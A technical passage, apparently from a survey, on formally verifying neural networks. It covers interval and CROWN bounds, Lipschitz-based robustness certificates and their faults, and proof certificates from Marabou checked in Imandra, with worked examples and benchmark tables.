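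The line classifier shows why splitting helps. If a, b and c are 0 and d ranges from 0 to 1, then k ranges from 0 to 8. The score for a horizontal line is then a step at k = 2.5 minus a step at k = 3.5. Interval arithmetic bounds each step separately, between 0 and 1, so it bounds the score between −1 and 1. The true score is never negative, because the second step is on only when the first is. If the user splits the range at d = 0.3125, k is at most 2.5 in the lower part, so both steps are off and interval arithmetic gives the exact score, 0.

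### When nobody can write the full specification

A common objection to all such work is that people use machine learning precisely where they have examples but no rule. A full specification of a pedestrian detector would be "if the image shows a pedestrian, the output is 'pedestrian'", but nobody can write "the image shows a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. A proof can then cover only the partial properties that people can write down.

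Safety certification makes this a practical problem. According to Brucker and Stell, the railway standard BS EN 50128 and the security standard Common Criteria require a formal specification at their highest levels. Developers must also be able to trace each requirement to the test cases that check it.

Brucker and Stell give two replies in the 2023 paper. The first is the Isabelle definition itself, which answers only half of the objection because it specifies what the network computes but not what it should compute. They also discuss properties that any network in a critical application should have, such as robustness, agreement with test data and a minimum gap between scores. This reply does answer the objection, though modestly. The properties can all be stated without defining a pedestrian, and a violation of any of them is a reason for concern.

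Even these general properties can be hard to state correctly. Consider the compass images and the requirement that changing one pixel of an arrow must not change its class. This sounds harmless. But darkening the sixth pixel of the NW arrow gives

```
1 1 1
1 1 1
1 0 1
```

(taking 1 as black), and darkening the fourth pixel of the NE arrow gives the same image. The requirement would put this image in two classes, so no classifier can meet it, and a failed proof would not be evidence about the network's quality. The conflict is easy to see here, but it might not be in a large set of labelled photographs, particularly if ε is large.

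The line classifier has the opposite problem, because its four robustness theorems are true and sensible but don't cover the grey pixel that the network classifies as a horizontal line. Someone could add a theorem about grey pixels, but the classifier's users would first have to decide how dark a pixel must be to count as part of a line, since a proof in Isabelle can't establish that threshold.

The objection is strongest for perception. It has much less force for a controller such as ACAS Xu, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds, because engineers can state what it must do in those terms. The objection is also a reason to make modest claims, not to give up on proofs. A theorem that a classifier assigns the same class to every image in a certain box is useful if readers can see which box, but reporting it as "the classifier is verified" would be misleading.

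### Theorems about every network of a kind

Some formalised theorems concern no particular network. The best known is the universal approximation theorem, for which Bryant, Woodcock and Foster (2025), in *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function*, gave a fully mechanised proof in Isabelle/HOL. For functions of one variable, the theorem is:

for every continuous function f on [a, b] and every ε > 0, there is a network g with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons such that |g(x) − f(x)| < ε for all x in [a, b].

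A sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a large weight on its input makes it almost a step. A network can therefore approximate f by a staircase, using one neuron for each stair. For f(x) = x² on [0, 1] and ε = 0.1, 25 stairs of width 0.04 are enough, because x² changes by at most 0.0784 over each stair. If the sigmoids are steep enough, their rounded edges add an error of less than the remaining 0.0216.

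This theorem is about what networks can represent. It shows that a network can be chosen to fit a given function f, whereas verification concerns a network that is already fixed. The theorem does not mention training, so it leaves open whether gradient descent would find g or anything like it, and a trained network may be bad even though a good one exists. The theorem also applies equally to every continuous f, including one that describes a controller steering into obstacles.

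The formal analysis of the sigmoid that accompanies the proof may be more useful for verification than the proof itself. A proof about a concrete sigmoid network needs facts about the function's growth and derivatives, for instance to bound its Lipschitz constant.

*Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (Cipollina and colleagues, 2025) proves in Lean a convergence theorem for a whole class of networks, Hopfield networks. In a Hopfield network, every neuron has the state 1 or −1, and all neurons may be connected to one another. To update neuron i, the network adds up the other neurons' states, weighted by w_ij, and sets the neuron to 1 if the sum reaches a threshold θ_i and to −1 otherwise. In its classical form, the theorem assumes that the weights are symmetric (w_ij = w_ji), that no neuron is connected to itself, and that neurons are updated one at a time, each of them again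 and again. The network then reaches a state that no further update changes.

The classical proof uses an energy,

E = −½·Σ w_ij·s_i·s_j + Σ θ_i·s_i,

where s_i is the state of neuron i. An update never increases E. If it leaves E the same but still changes a neuron, the sum was exactly at the threshold and the neuron went from −1 to 1. The network cannot return to an earlier state, since every change either lowers the energy or keeps it level and adds a 1. With n neurons there are only 2^n states, so the changes must stop.

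The theorem guarantees that the network converges, but not that it settles in the intended state. Consider two neurons with both weights 1 and both thresholds 0, starting from (1, −1). If the second neuron updates first, it copies the first and the network settles at (1, 1). If the first neuron updates first, the network settles at (−1, −1), which is the wrong answer if the network was meant to recall (1, 1).

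The network may never settle if the assumptions do not hold. If both neurons update simultaneously, it alternates between (1, −1) and (−1, 1) forever. With weights of 1 in one direction and −1 in the other, it cycles through all four states even when the neurons update one at a time.

Unlike universal approximation, the convergence theorem applies to a particular trained model, once someone has checked that the model's weights are symmetric. It then guarantees that the network settles, but not that it settles on the right pattern. A feedforward network such as the line classifier always finishes after a fixed number of layers, so a guarantee of settling adds nothing for it.

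## Bounds computed by verified procedures: intervals, linear relaxations and Lipschitz constants

The closed form of the line classifier gives its exact output for every image, but only because its 16 hidden neurons all depend on one number. For most trained networks, a user has to rely on bounds. A bounding procedure takes a region of inputs and computes a region that contains every output the network can produce from them. If the computed region contains no outputs that violate the property, the property holds. Otherwise, the property may still hold, because the violating outputs may be ones the network never produces.

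As with any verified checker, one correctness proof then covers every network and every query.

### Soundness for one operator and for a whole graph

Let a describe a region, for instance by a lower and an upper limit for each entry of a tensor, and let γ(a) be the set of tensors in that region. For each operator τ, the procedure needs a rule τ̂ that turns descriptions of the operator's inputs into a description of its output. The rule is sound if

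x_1 ∈ γ(a_1), …, x_k ∈ γ(a_k) implies ⟦τ⟧(x_1, …, x_k) ∈ γ(τ̂(a_1, …, a_k)).

For ReLU on an interval [l, u], the rule applies the function to both endpoints and returns [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. This is sound because ReLU never decreases, and applying the function to both endpoints is sound for tanh and the sigmoid for the same reason. It fails for sine, which is 0 at both ends of [0, π] but reaches 1 in between. A rule that always returned [−1, 1] would be sound for sine but imprecise.

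The upper bound of a weighted sum is computed from the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. For the lower bound, these choices are reversed.

George and colleagues extend soundness to whole TorchLean graphs by induction over the nodes. Every node comes after its parents, so when the proof reaches a node, the parents' values have already been shown to lie in their regions. The soundness of the node's own rule then implies that the node's value lies in its region, and the last step proves this for the output. Supporting another operator requires proving that its rule is sound, but the induction stays the same.

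The theorem applies to a node only if the evaluator and the bounding procedure both return a result for it and every operator in the graph has a proved rule. TorchLean's *Verification* lists the operators with proved rules: inputs and constants, addition, subtraction, entrywise multiplication, ReLU, linear layers, multiplication by a fixed matrix, tanh, sigmoid, sine and cosine. The program also runs on softmax and on a tiny transformer, but the theorem does not cover those results. Some of the program's rules, especially for transcendental functions, are heuristics that the guide marks as unsound.

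### Intervals on the example network

With x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, the interval rules give:

- z1 = 2·x1 + x2 lies in [0, 3], and z2 = x2 − x1 lies in [−1, 1]
- f1 lies in [0, 3], and f2 lies in [0, 1]
- y = 2·f2 − f1 lies in [0 − 3, 2 − 0] = [−3, 2]

The bound y ≤ 2 is true but too loose to prove y < 1.5. y could reach 2 only if f2 were 1 and f1 were 0. In the input box, f2 is 1 only at (0, 1), where f1 is also 1. The intervals bound each neuron separately, so they can't rule out this combination.

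Splitting the box tightens the bound on y. If x2 is at most 0.5, then f2 is at most 0.5 and y is at most 1. If x2 is at least 0.5, then f1 is at least 0.5 and y is at most 1.5, which is not enough because the property requires y to be strictly below 1.5. Splitting at x2 = 0.6 instead gives upper bounds of 1.2 and 1.4, and the property follows. But splitting is impractical for images, since halving the range of each of 784 pixels produces 2^784 boxes.

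The same loss of information occurs in classifiers. In an example from TorchLean's guide, an input x between 0 and 1 produces the scores x and x − 0.1 for two classes. The first score is always 0.1 higher than the second, but separate intervals for the scores, [0, 1] and [−0.1, 0.9], show only that it is at most 0.9 lower.

### Linear relaxations

CROWN keeps more information by bounding each neuron between two affine functions of the network's inputs instead of two numbers. Linear layers need no approximation. A ReLU neuron needs one only if the interval [l, u] for its pre-activation z contains both negative and positive numbers, because otherwise ReLU is the identity or zero on the whole interval.

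For an interval with l < 0 < u, the upper bound is the straight line through (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

This holds because ReLU is convex, so its graph stays below any chord. The lower bound is ReLU(z) ≥ α·z for any α from 0 to 1.

In the example network, z1 is never negative, so f1 = z1. For the other neuron, l = −1 and u = 1, and the line is f2 ≤ (z2 + 1)/2. Substituting both into the formula for y gives

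y = 2·f2 − f1 ≤ (z2 + 1) − z1 = (x2 − x1 + 1) − (2·x1 + x2) = 1 − 3·x1.

Since x1 is at least 0, y is at most 1. This proves the property without splitting, and the bound is exact because the network returns 1 at (0, 1). The bound improves because x2 cancels out, which can't happen once each neuron is represented by a separate interval.

The lower bound on y, 2α·z2 − z1, depends on α. With α = 0, it is −2·x1 − x2, which is at least −3, the true minimum of y. With α = 1, it is x2 − 4·x1, which can fall to −4. In a deeper network, the best α for each neuron depends on the layers after it. The α-CROWN optimiser searches for good values, and the search needs no correctness proof because every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. TorchLean includes a Lean theorem that the ReLU rule is sound for any such α.

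CROWN usually works backwards from the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two class scores. At each neuron it uses the upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line if negative. For the scores x and x − 0.1, the difference simplifies to 0.1 before CROWN inserts any bounds on x, so it certifies the correct margin.

### Thirty queries about handwritten digits

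George and colleagues tried these procedures on 30 competition queries about fully connected networks that classify MNIST digits. Each procedure returns "safe" if the computed bounds exclude the bad outputs and "unknown" otherwise.

| Where it ran | Method | Safe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | CROWN, backwards from the property | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | CROWN with imported α values | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
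| External program, CPU | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| External program, GPU | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

Interval bounds settled no queries, which is unsurprising given how much precision they lose even on a two-neuron network. Importing optimised α values into Lean saved time but settled no further queries. George and colleagues infer from this that further progress needs tighter bounds on the hidden neurons, or splitting. The external results don't count as TorchLean results until Lean has replayed the bounds behind them.

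The six "safe" answers in the Lean rows, which George and colleagues describe as "Lean-verified", are outputs of a compiled program, not kernel-checked theorems about the real-valued networks. This is because the runs used Lean's built-in 64-bit floating point, whose operations the kernel can't evaluate.

The soundness theorem doesn't close this gap by itself, because it assumes that the arithmetic behaves as intended. With ordinary rounding, a computed interval can fail to contain the exact value. Errors of this size are very unlikely to have changed any of the six answers, but a proof would have to account for them.

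TorchLean's guide describes a "claim ladder" that helps show what is missing. The lowest rung is that the file runs. The higher rungs are, in order, a well-formed graph, a checker that accepts, a soundness theorem that covers the graph's operators, and a link between the theorem's arithmetic and the run's. The MNIST test lacks that last link.

TorchLean's more recent README has stricter wording, under which an accepted check is only a report that the checker accepted. A guarantee about the network also requires the checker's soundness theorem and its hypotheses, and a Lean proof requires kernel-checked evidence of acceptance. The project has also moved its arithmetic to FloatLib, a library that includes intervals and a tactic, `roundoff`, that proves bounds on an operator's rounding error for every IEEE format.

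### Turning a computed bound into a theorem

One way to obtain a kernel proof is to calculate with numbers the kernel can compute with. LeanCert, a Lean library of verified checkers, uses rationals or dyadic numbers, which are integers multiplied by powers of 2. Every finite floating-point weight is dyadic, so converting the weights is exact. A soundness theorem then turns a successful check into a statement about the reals. The library's machine-learning modules cover ReLU, sigmoid, attention, layer normalisation and residual connections.

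LeanCert lets the user choose how to establish that the check returned true. In `kernel` mode, the kernel evaluates the checker itself. The default, `native`, uses `native_decide`. In `auto` mode, LeanCert tries the kernel first and reports when it falls back to compiled code. Kernel evaluation would be trivial for the example network, whose bounds involve only small whole numbers and halves. It might not be for an image classifier, because a single layer from 784 pixels to 256 neurons has 200,704 weights, and the interval rule uses each of them twice.

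Intervals can also use floating-point endpoints if the procedure rounds them outwards. George and colleagues have proved such interval rules sound for single operations in `IEEE32Exec`, their bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic.

These methods bound the outputs of the real-valued network, but Szász and colleagues showed that such bounds need not contain the outputs of the deployed program. TorchLean's *Runtime Approximation* recommends proving the bound over the reals, proving a limit on the difference between the real and the rounded calculation, and widening the bound by that limit. The earlier rounding analysis of the example network followed this pattern, and CROWN's y ≤ 1 supplies the real-valued bound it needs. TorchLean's *Float32 Soundness* adds that the argument must keep the conditions that exclude overflow and other nonfinite results.

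### Lipschitz constants

Intervals and CROWN have to process the whole network again for every new input region. A Lipschitz constant is a number L, computed once for the network, such that

‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x̂‖ for all inputs x and x̂.

Distances here are Euclidean. The usual way to find a Lipschitz constant L is to bound each layer separately. The operator norm of a matrix M, written ‖M‖, is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, because |ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)| ≤ |a − b| in every coordinate, and biases cancel when one output is subtracted from another. The product of the operator norms of the layers' weight matrices is therefore a Lipschitz constant for the network.

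For the example network, ‖W1‖ = (1 + √13)/2, about 2.303, and ‖W2‖ = √5, about 2.236, so their product is about 5.15. The true Lipschitz constant is √17, about 4.12, which is the length of (−4, 1), the steepest gradient among the network's affine pieces. The product is larger because the direction W1 stretches most is not the one the output layer responds to most strongly.

Overestimating the Lipschitz constant can make a proof fail. At the centre of the input box, (0.5, 0.5), y is −1.5, and every point of the box is within √0.5, about 0.707, of the centre. The true constant gives an upper bound on y of −1.5 + 4.12 × 0.707, or about 1.42, which proves the property, but 5.15 gives a bound of about 2.14, which does not. The overestimates also multiply with depth, so if each of nine layers adds 10%, the product is too large by a factor of about 2.4.

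Bounds on derivatives can be tighter inside a given region. George and colleagues compute interval bounds on first and second derivatives for networks trained to satisfy a differential equation. These networks use smooth activations such as tanh. The same idea can be applied by hand to the example network. Within the input box, the first neuron has slope 1 and the second has a slope s between 0 and 1. The partial derivatives of y are −2 − 2s, which lies in [−4, −2], and 2s − 1, which lies in [−1, 1]. The gradient's length is then at most √17, which is the exact answer. Unlike the product of norms, this bound holds only inside the box.

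Brucker and Stell's Isabelle theory of Lipschitz continuity can handle the example network once a user pads W2 to a square matrix, which leaves its norm at √5. But to apply any theorem about norms to a trained network, the user also needs a proven upper bound on each norm. Even ‖W1‖ is irrational, so a program that calculates with fractions must approximate it from above.

### A robustness test that needs only the output

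Leino and colleagues used Lipschitz constants to certify individual classifications in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). They bound how fast the difference between two class scores can change, rather than using one constant for the whole output. For classes i and j, the constant L_ij is the product of the norms of all layers but the last, times the length of the difference between rows i and j of the last weight matrix.

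Suppose the network returns the scores v, and class j has the highest. The test certifies the answer for perturbations of length up to ε if

v_j − v_i > ε·L_ij for every other class i.

Changing the input by a distance of at most ε can reduce class j's lead over class i by at most ε·L_ij, so class j still scores higher if its original lead exceeds that amount. The test uses only the scores and the constants, not the input itself.

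The padded example network returns (y, 0), so it can serve as a two-class classifier. At (0, 1) the scores are 1 and 0, and L is 5.15. The test certifies the answer for every ε below 1/5.15, about 0.194. The nearest point with equal scores is about 0.243 away.

### Faults in an unverified certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, examined the program that Leino and colleagues had published and found that it could certify answers that are not robust. They identified three faults:

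- **Normalisation.** To estimate a layer's norm, the program repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's matrices and rescales it to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it added 10^-9 to the length before dividing. In layers with small weights this addition is no longer negligible, so the vector shrinks and the estimated norm comes out too low.
- **Ties.** The program should have compared the winning class with every other class, but it skipped any class whose score equalled the winner's. If all scores were equal, it compared nothing and certified the answer for every ε, although a tiny change to the input could change the class.
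- **Rounding.** With extremely small weights, floating-point arithmetic rounded the Lipschitz constants to 0, so every answer passed.

The normalisation fault could make an ordinary model look extremely robust. On one MNIST model not trained for robustness, the program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and certified at ε = 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images.

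They reported the normalisation and tie bugs to the developers. They still consider the program good enough for training robust networks, but they object to relying on it afterwards to certify answers in a safety-critical system.

Apart from the bugs, power iteration was also an unsuitable way to estimate the norms, because its estimates approach the norm from below and a sound certifier needs an upper bound. The method starts from some vector x, repeatedly replaces it by MᵀM·x, and takes ‖M·x‖/‖x‖ as the estimate. This ratio is the factor by which M stretches x, so it can't exceed the norm, which is the largest such factor. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretch, the estimates may not even converge to the norm.

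### The certifier verified in Dafny

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each procedure requires and guarantees, and Dafny turns these conditions into logical formulas for an automated solver. The procedure that bounds a matrix's norm must return a value at least as large as the norm, a guarantee the normalisation bug would violate. The tie bug would violate the final test's guarantee that any answer it accepts is robust.

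Dafny is an automated program verifier. Unlike proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean, it has no small kernel that rechecks the solver's work, so users have to trust the solver, the translation into formulas and the compiler. Tobler and colleagues also entered some mathematics as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two facts about matrix norms. These are textbook results, so the main risk is an error in stating them. In Isabelle or Lean, one could prove them from the library.

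The new certifier replaces power iteration with Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with M_0 = M and computes

M_(i+1) = M_iᵀ·M_i.

Each step squares the operator norm. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is easy to calculate and never smaller than the operator norm. Taking the Frobenius norm of M_n and then n further square roots therefore gives an upper bound on ‖M‖. On W1, whose norm is about 2.3028, the two methods approach from opposite sides:

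| Steps | Power iteration from (1, 0) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2361 | 2.6458 |
| 1 | 2.2955 | 2.3596 |
| 2 | 2.3020 | 2.3058 |

Dafny compiles its real numbers to exact fractions, whose numerators and denominators would quickly become very large as the matrices are multiplied. To limit this growth, the certifier divides the matrix at each step by an upper bound on its Frobenius norm and truncates the entries to 16 decimal places. It adds a bound on the truncation error back into the final result, so the result is still an upper bound. The certifier also needs upper bounds on square roots, which it computes with Heron's method, repeatedly replacing a guess r for √x by (r + x/r)/2. If the first guess is at least √x, every later one is too, so stopping early gives a looser bound that is still valid.

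### How well the verified certifier works

Tobler and colleagues trained three image classifiers with Leino and colleagues' method, which keeps the Lipschitz constants small, and certified the classifiers' answers on the standard test sets.

| Test set | Hidden neurons | ε | Time to compute the constants | Certified | Certified and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,024 in 8 layers | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.74% | 95.40% |
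| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 1,664 in 12 layers | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 83.65% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour images) | 1,536 in 8 layers | 0.141 | 19 hours | 46.12% | 35.95% |

The long computations run only once per network. After that, certifying each answer takes about 8 milliseconds, including reading and printing, regardless of the network's size.

The verified program is only slightly less precise than the unverified one. Its certified shares are 0.02 to 0.30 percentage points lower on the same networks. On MNIST, Tobler and colleagues also attacked the network to get an upper bound on its robustness, and the certified share was only 1.72 percentage points below that bound.

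The weak CIFAR-10 result seems to come mainly from the network. The certifier supports only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and the one used here classifies just 57.7% of the images correctly. With more advanced architectures and unverified certifiers, 78.1% of the images are both correctly classified and certified at the same ε. Biases would be easy to add, since they cancel in the proof, and Tobler and colleagues think an extension to convolutional networks may be possible.

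The good results also depend on the training method. Training a network only for accuracy does nothing to keep its layer norms small, and if their product is large, the test certifies almost nothing. CROWN does not require special training, although the MNIST queries show that its bounds can be too loose as well.

### The remaining floating-point gap

The certifier calculates exactly, so it avoids the rounding fault in the older program. But it defines robustness for a real-valued network, which also calculates exactly, while the scores it receives come from a floating-point program. The theorem covers only inputs for which the real-valued network returns exactly those scores. The program's actual input is usually not one of them, because the real-valued network would return slightly different scores for it.

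Tobler and colleagues list this gap as future work. Murray's floating-point test, described earlier, addresses it by subtracting error terms from the margin. With worst-case error bounds for 32-bit arithmetic, nearly all the MNIST certificates pass this stricter test, but fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 ones do.

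## Checking the certificates of automated verifiers

Verified bounding procedures do all their calculations in verified code and settle fewer queries than tools such as α,β-CROWN. With certificates, a fast, unverified program can search for a proof by any method and record what it finds. A verified checker then only has to confirm the record, which is much simpler than searching for the proof.

### Why UNSAT needs more evidence than SAT

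Running the network once on the counterexample confirms a SAT answer, but an UNSAT answer is a claim about every allowed input, and for some queries its certificate probably has to be very long. Deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a bad output is NP-complete, even if the query only bounds the inputs and outputs. Isac, Barrett and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) that if every UNSAT answer had a certificate of polynomial size, NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, in which case no polynomial in the size of the query bounds the size of the certificates.

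Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 verification competition also included queries with planted counterexamples. Such tests can expose a faulty tool, but they can't confirm its answer to a new query. A certificate supports one particular answer, and it is equally good evidence whether or not the verifier that produced it has bugs.

### Contradiction vectors

Isac and colleagues added certificates to Marabou, and knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could produce them. Marabou translates a query into linear equations, bounds on the variables and a list of ReLU constraints. For the example network, the equations are:

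1. 2·x1 + x2 − z1 = 0
2. x2 − x1 − z2 = 0
3. 2·f2 − f1 − y = 0
4. f1 − z1 − aux1 = 0
5. f2 − z2 − aux2 = 0

The variables aux1 and aux2 are the amounts that the ReLUs add to their inputs. An active neuron passes its input z on unchanged, so its aux is 0. An inactive neuron outputs 0 when z is negative, so its aux is −z.

The bounds on x1, x2 and y come from the query. The others come from propagating intervals forward through the network:

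| Variable | x1, x2 | z1, f1, aux1 | z2 | f2 | aux2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | [0, 1] | [0, 3] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [1.5, 2] |

Let x be the vector of all nine variables, A the matrix of coefficients, and l and u the vectors of lower and upper bounds. The certificates rest on a version of the Farkas lemma, a classical theorem about systems of linear constraints. It states that exactly one of the following is true:

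- Some x satisfies A·x = 0 and l ≤ x ≤ u.
- There is a vector w, with one entry per equation, such that wᵀ·A·x < 0 for every x with l ≤ x ≤ u.

Such a w is called a contradiction vector. To check one, a program multiplies each equation by its entry in w and adds the results, which gives a single expression c·x with c = wᵀ·A. The largest value of this expression within the bounds is

U = Σ c_j·u_j over the positive c_j + Σ c_j·l_j over the negative c_j,

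and the program accepts w if U is negative.

The soundness proof is short. Suppose some x satisfies the equations and the bounds. The equations give c·x = wᵀ·(A·x) = wᵀ·0 = 0, but the bounds give c·x ≤ U < 0. This is a contradiction, so no such x exists.

The lemma's other half, that a contradiction vector exists whenever the constraints have no solution, is harder to prove, but a checker doesn't need it. If it were false, some correct UNSAT answers would have no certificate, but the checker would still reject every incorrect UNSAT answer.

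### A certificate for the example network

The equations and bounds alone do have a solution: let f2 and aux2 be 1, y be 2 and everything else be 0. This isn't a counterexample, because z2 is 0 and the network would compute f2 = 0. But since a solution exists, no contradiction vector does, and the verifier has to use a ReLU constraint. It splits the query into two cases according to the phase of the second neuron, and each case adds bounds:

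| Case | Added bounds | w | Combined expression | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | z2 ≤ 0, f2 = 0 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 2·f2 − f1 − y | 0 − 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 |
| Active | z2 ≥ 0, aux2 = 0 | (−1, 2, 1, 1, −2) | x2 − 4·x1 − y − aux1 + 2·aux2 | 1 − 0 − 1.5 − 0 + 0 = −0.5 |

Both values are negative, so neither case contains a bad output, and y < 1.5 follows.

The second vector records a chain of substitutions into equation 3, y = 2·f2 − f1. Equations 5 and 2 give f2 = x2 − x1 + aux2, and equations 4 and 1 give f1 = 2·x1 + x2 + aux1. The result is y = x2 − 4·x1 − aux1 + 2·aux2. When both aux variables are 0, this is the formula for the first triangle in the network's piecewise affine form.

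The certificate is a tree. Its root is the original query, each internal node is a case split, and each leaf has a contradiction vector. Each vector may use the bounds from every split between its leaf and the root.

Suppose a faulty verifier reported UNSAT for y ≥ 1, although the network returns 1 at (0, 1). In the active case, the vector above would give 1 − 1 = 0, which isn't negative, so the check would fail. No other vector could pass, because the values the network computes at (0, 1) satisfy all the constraints of that case.

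### How Marabou records its proofs

Marabou solves the linear part of a query with the Simplex algorithm, which repeatedly adds multiples of equations to one another, so every equation it derives is a linear combination of the original ones. Marabou only has to track the multipliers and write them out when an equation contradicts the bounds.

The solver also tightens bounds, often thousands of times, and storing a separate proof each time would use too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep two vectors per variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one to justify its current upper bound. When a bound improves, they update its vector so that the bound can still be derived directly from the original equations using that vector. With n variables and m equations, the vectors take space proportional to n·m, regardless of the number of tightenings.

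Some tightenings use a ReLU, so they can't be justified by adding equations. At the root of the example query, equation 3 gives 2·f2 = y + f1 ≥ 1.5, so f2 is at least 0.75. A neuron with a positive output must be active, so z2 is also at least 0.75. The certificate stores such a step as a lemma with the new bound, a vector that proves the earlier bound, and the name of the rule that connects them. The checker has a fixed list of permitted rules.

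These lemmas can greatly reduce splitting. Once z2 ≥ 0.75 is known, the vector (−1, 1, 1, 1, 0) refutes the example query at the root. It gives 2·f2 − 3·x1 − z2 − y − aux1, which is at most 2 − 0 − 0.75 − 1.5 − 0 = −0.25.

Isac and colleagues tested their system on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou answered UNSAT on 113 of the 180 queries, and the certificates had over 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per query. The checker rejected only 77 leaves, spread over 16 queries, probably because rounding errors had corrupted the vectors. The SMT solver cvc5 refuted each rejected leaf in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers to those queries were still correct.

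A vector can still be a valid proof after rounding. If the first entry of (−1, 2, 1, 1, −2) came out as −1.01, z1 would no longer cancel, but its bounds would limit the largest value to −0.48 instead of −0.5, and the proof would still hold. A vector fails when the margin is smaller than the accumulated error.

Recording proofs made Marabou 5.7% slower on average. The true slowdown is probably larger, because Isac and colleagues had to switch off the bound-tightening methods that didn't yet support proof recording.

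Their checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, so a user who doubts the verifier has some reason to doubt the checker too.

### The checker in Imandra

Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra, with exact arithmetic and a proof of soundness. It uses a slightly different form of the Farkas lemma. Besides the equations, it treats each bound as an expression that must be at least 0, such as y − 1.5 for y ≥ 1.5. A valid certificate adds multiples of the equations and non-negative multiples of the bounds so that all variables cancel and a negative constant remains. In the inactive case of the example, this is

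(2·f2 − f1 − y) + 2·(0 − f2) + (f1 − 0) + (y − 1.5) = −1.5.

For any solution, the first bracket would be 0 and the other three terms at least 0, so their sum couldn't be −1.5.

Desmartin and colleagues chose this form because existing Coq proofs of the matrix version depend on large matrix libraries, whereas Imandra's automation handles polynomials well. They prove only the direction needed for soundness, in a little under 200 lines including auxiliary lemmas. Imandra needed help to link the polynomials back to Marabou's matrix and bounds, because the polynomial for the i-th bound has its one nonzero coefficient at position i, while the function that tests whether a vector respects its bounds works recursively through a list.

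The checker's main function, `check_tree`, works as follows:

1. At a leaf, it builds the combination from the contradiction vector and tests whether the result is a negative constant.
2. At a ReLU split, it confirms that the query really contains that ReLU constraint. It then computes the bounds for the two cases and checks both subtrees.
3. At a split on a single variable, where one case has x_i ≤ k and the other has x_i ≥ k, it does the same without looking for a constraint.

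The checker accepts the tree only if every test succeeds. It has to search for the ReLU constraint because a split is valid only if one of its two cases must be true. A split on whether a variable is at most k or at least k always meets this condition, but a split into f = 0 and f = z meets it only if a ReLU connects the two variables.

### Why the checker is sound

The theorem is that if `check_tree` accepts a tree for a query, then no assignment satisfies the query's equations, bounds and ReLU constraints. The proof has three parts.

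If the checker accepts a leaf, the Farkas lemma implies that the linear constraints at that leaf have no solution. Adding the ReLU constraints can't create one.

When a query is split into two cases, any solution of the query must also be a solution of one of the cases. If the split neuron has z < 0 in the solution, the ReLU constraint gives f = 0, so the solution satisfies the inactive bounds, z ≤ 0 and f = 0. If z ≥ 0, the constraint gives f = z and therefore aux = 0, so the solution satisfies the active bounds, z ≥ 0 and aux = 0. All other variables keep their old bounds.

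**Induction.** Suppose that the checker accepts a tree with a split at its root and that some assignment solves the query. By the previous part, the same assignment solves one of the two cases. But the checker accepted both subtrees, so by the induction hypothesis neither case has a solution, which is a contradiction.

The printed lemma about ReLU splits appears to contain a slip in the active case, where it sets the *upper* bound of z to 0. With that bound the lemma would be false, because at the input (0, 1), z2 is 1, which would violate the bounds of both cases. The program and the written proof both use z ≥ 0, and Imandra checked the program's version.

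Users still have to trust Imandra itself, which has no small kernel.

### What exactness costs

Desmartin and colleagues ran the checker on two sets of queries. In the first, a network predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, and in the second, a network steers a robot.

| | Collision avoidance | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | 137 | 32 |
| UNSAT certificates produced | 293 | 213 |
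| Certificates under 5 MB, which they checked | 276 | 180 |
| Average time for Marabou to solve the query | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average time for the C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average time for the Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every certificate. The Imandra checker took almost five times as long as Marabou took to find the answer, and roughly 900 to 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute its slowness to exact arithmetic and to storing vectors as lists, which are easy to reason about but inefficient when most entries are 0.

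An earlier version shows the same trade-off. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, tried both lists and sparse vectors based on search trees. The sparse vectors were faster, but the team concentrated on verifying the list version. Compiled through OCaml, that version was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker on ACAS Xu certificates, though no certificate took more than 40 minutes to check.

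Half a minute per certificate is acceptable for a safety-critical controller, which people verify once and use for years. The size limit is more worrying, because long proofs come from hard queries, where a verifier has more opportunities to go wrong. The limit excluded 17 collision-avoidance certificates and 33 robot-navigation ones, about 6% and 15% of the totals.

Marabou also ran without its ReLU lemmas in this evaluation. The Imandra program can check them, but Desmartin and colleagues haven't yet proved that part sound. Leaving out the lemmas adds one split on the example network, but the team considers them key to solving the query at all on larger networks. A soundness proof for the lemma check therefore looks like the most valuable one still missing.

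### Replaying α,β-CROWN's bounds in Lean

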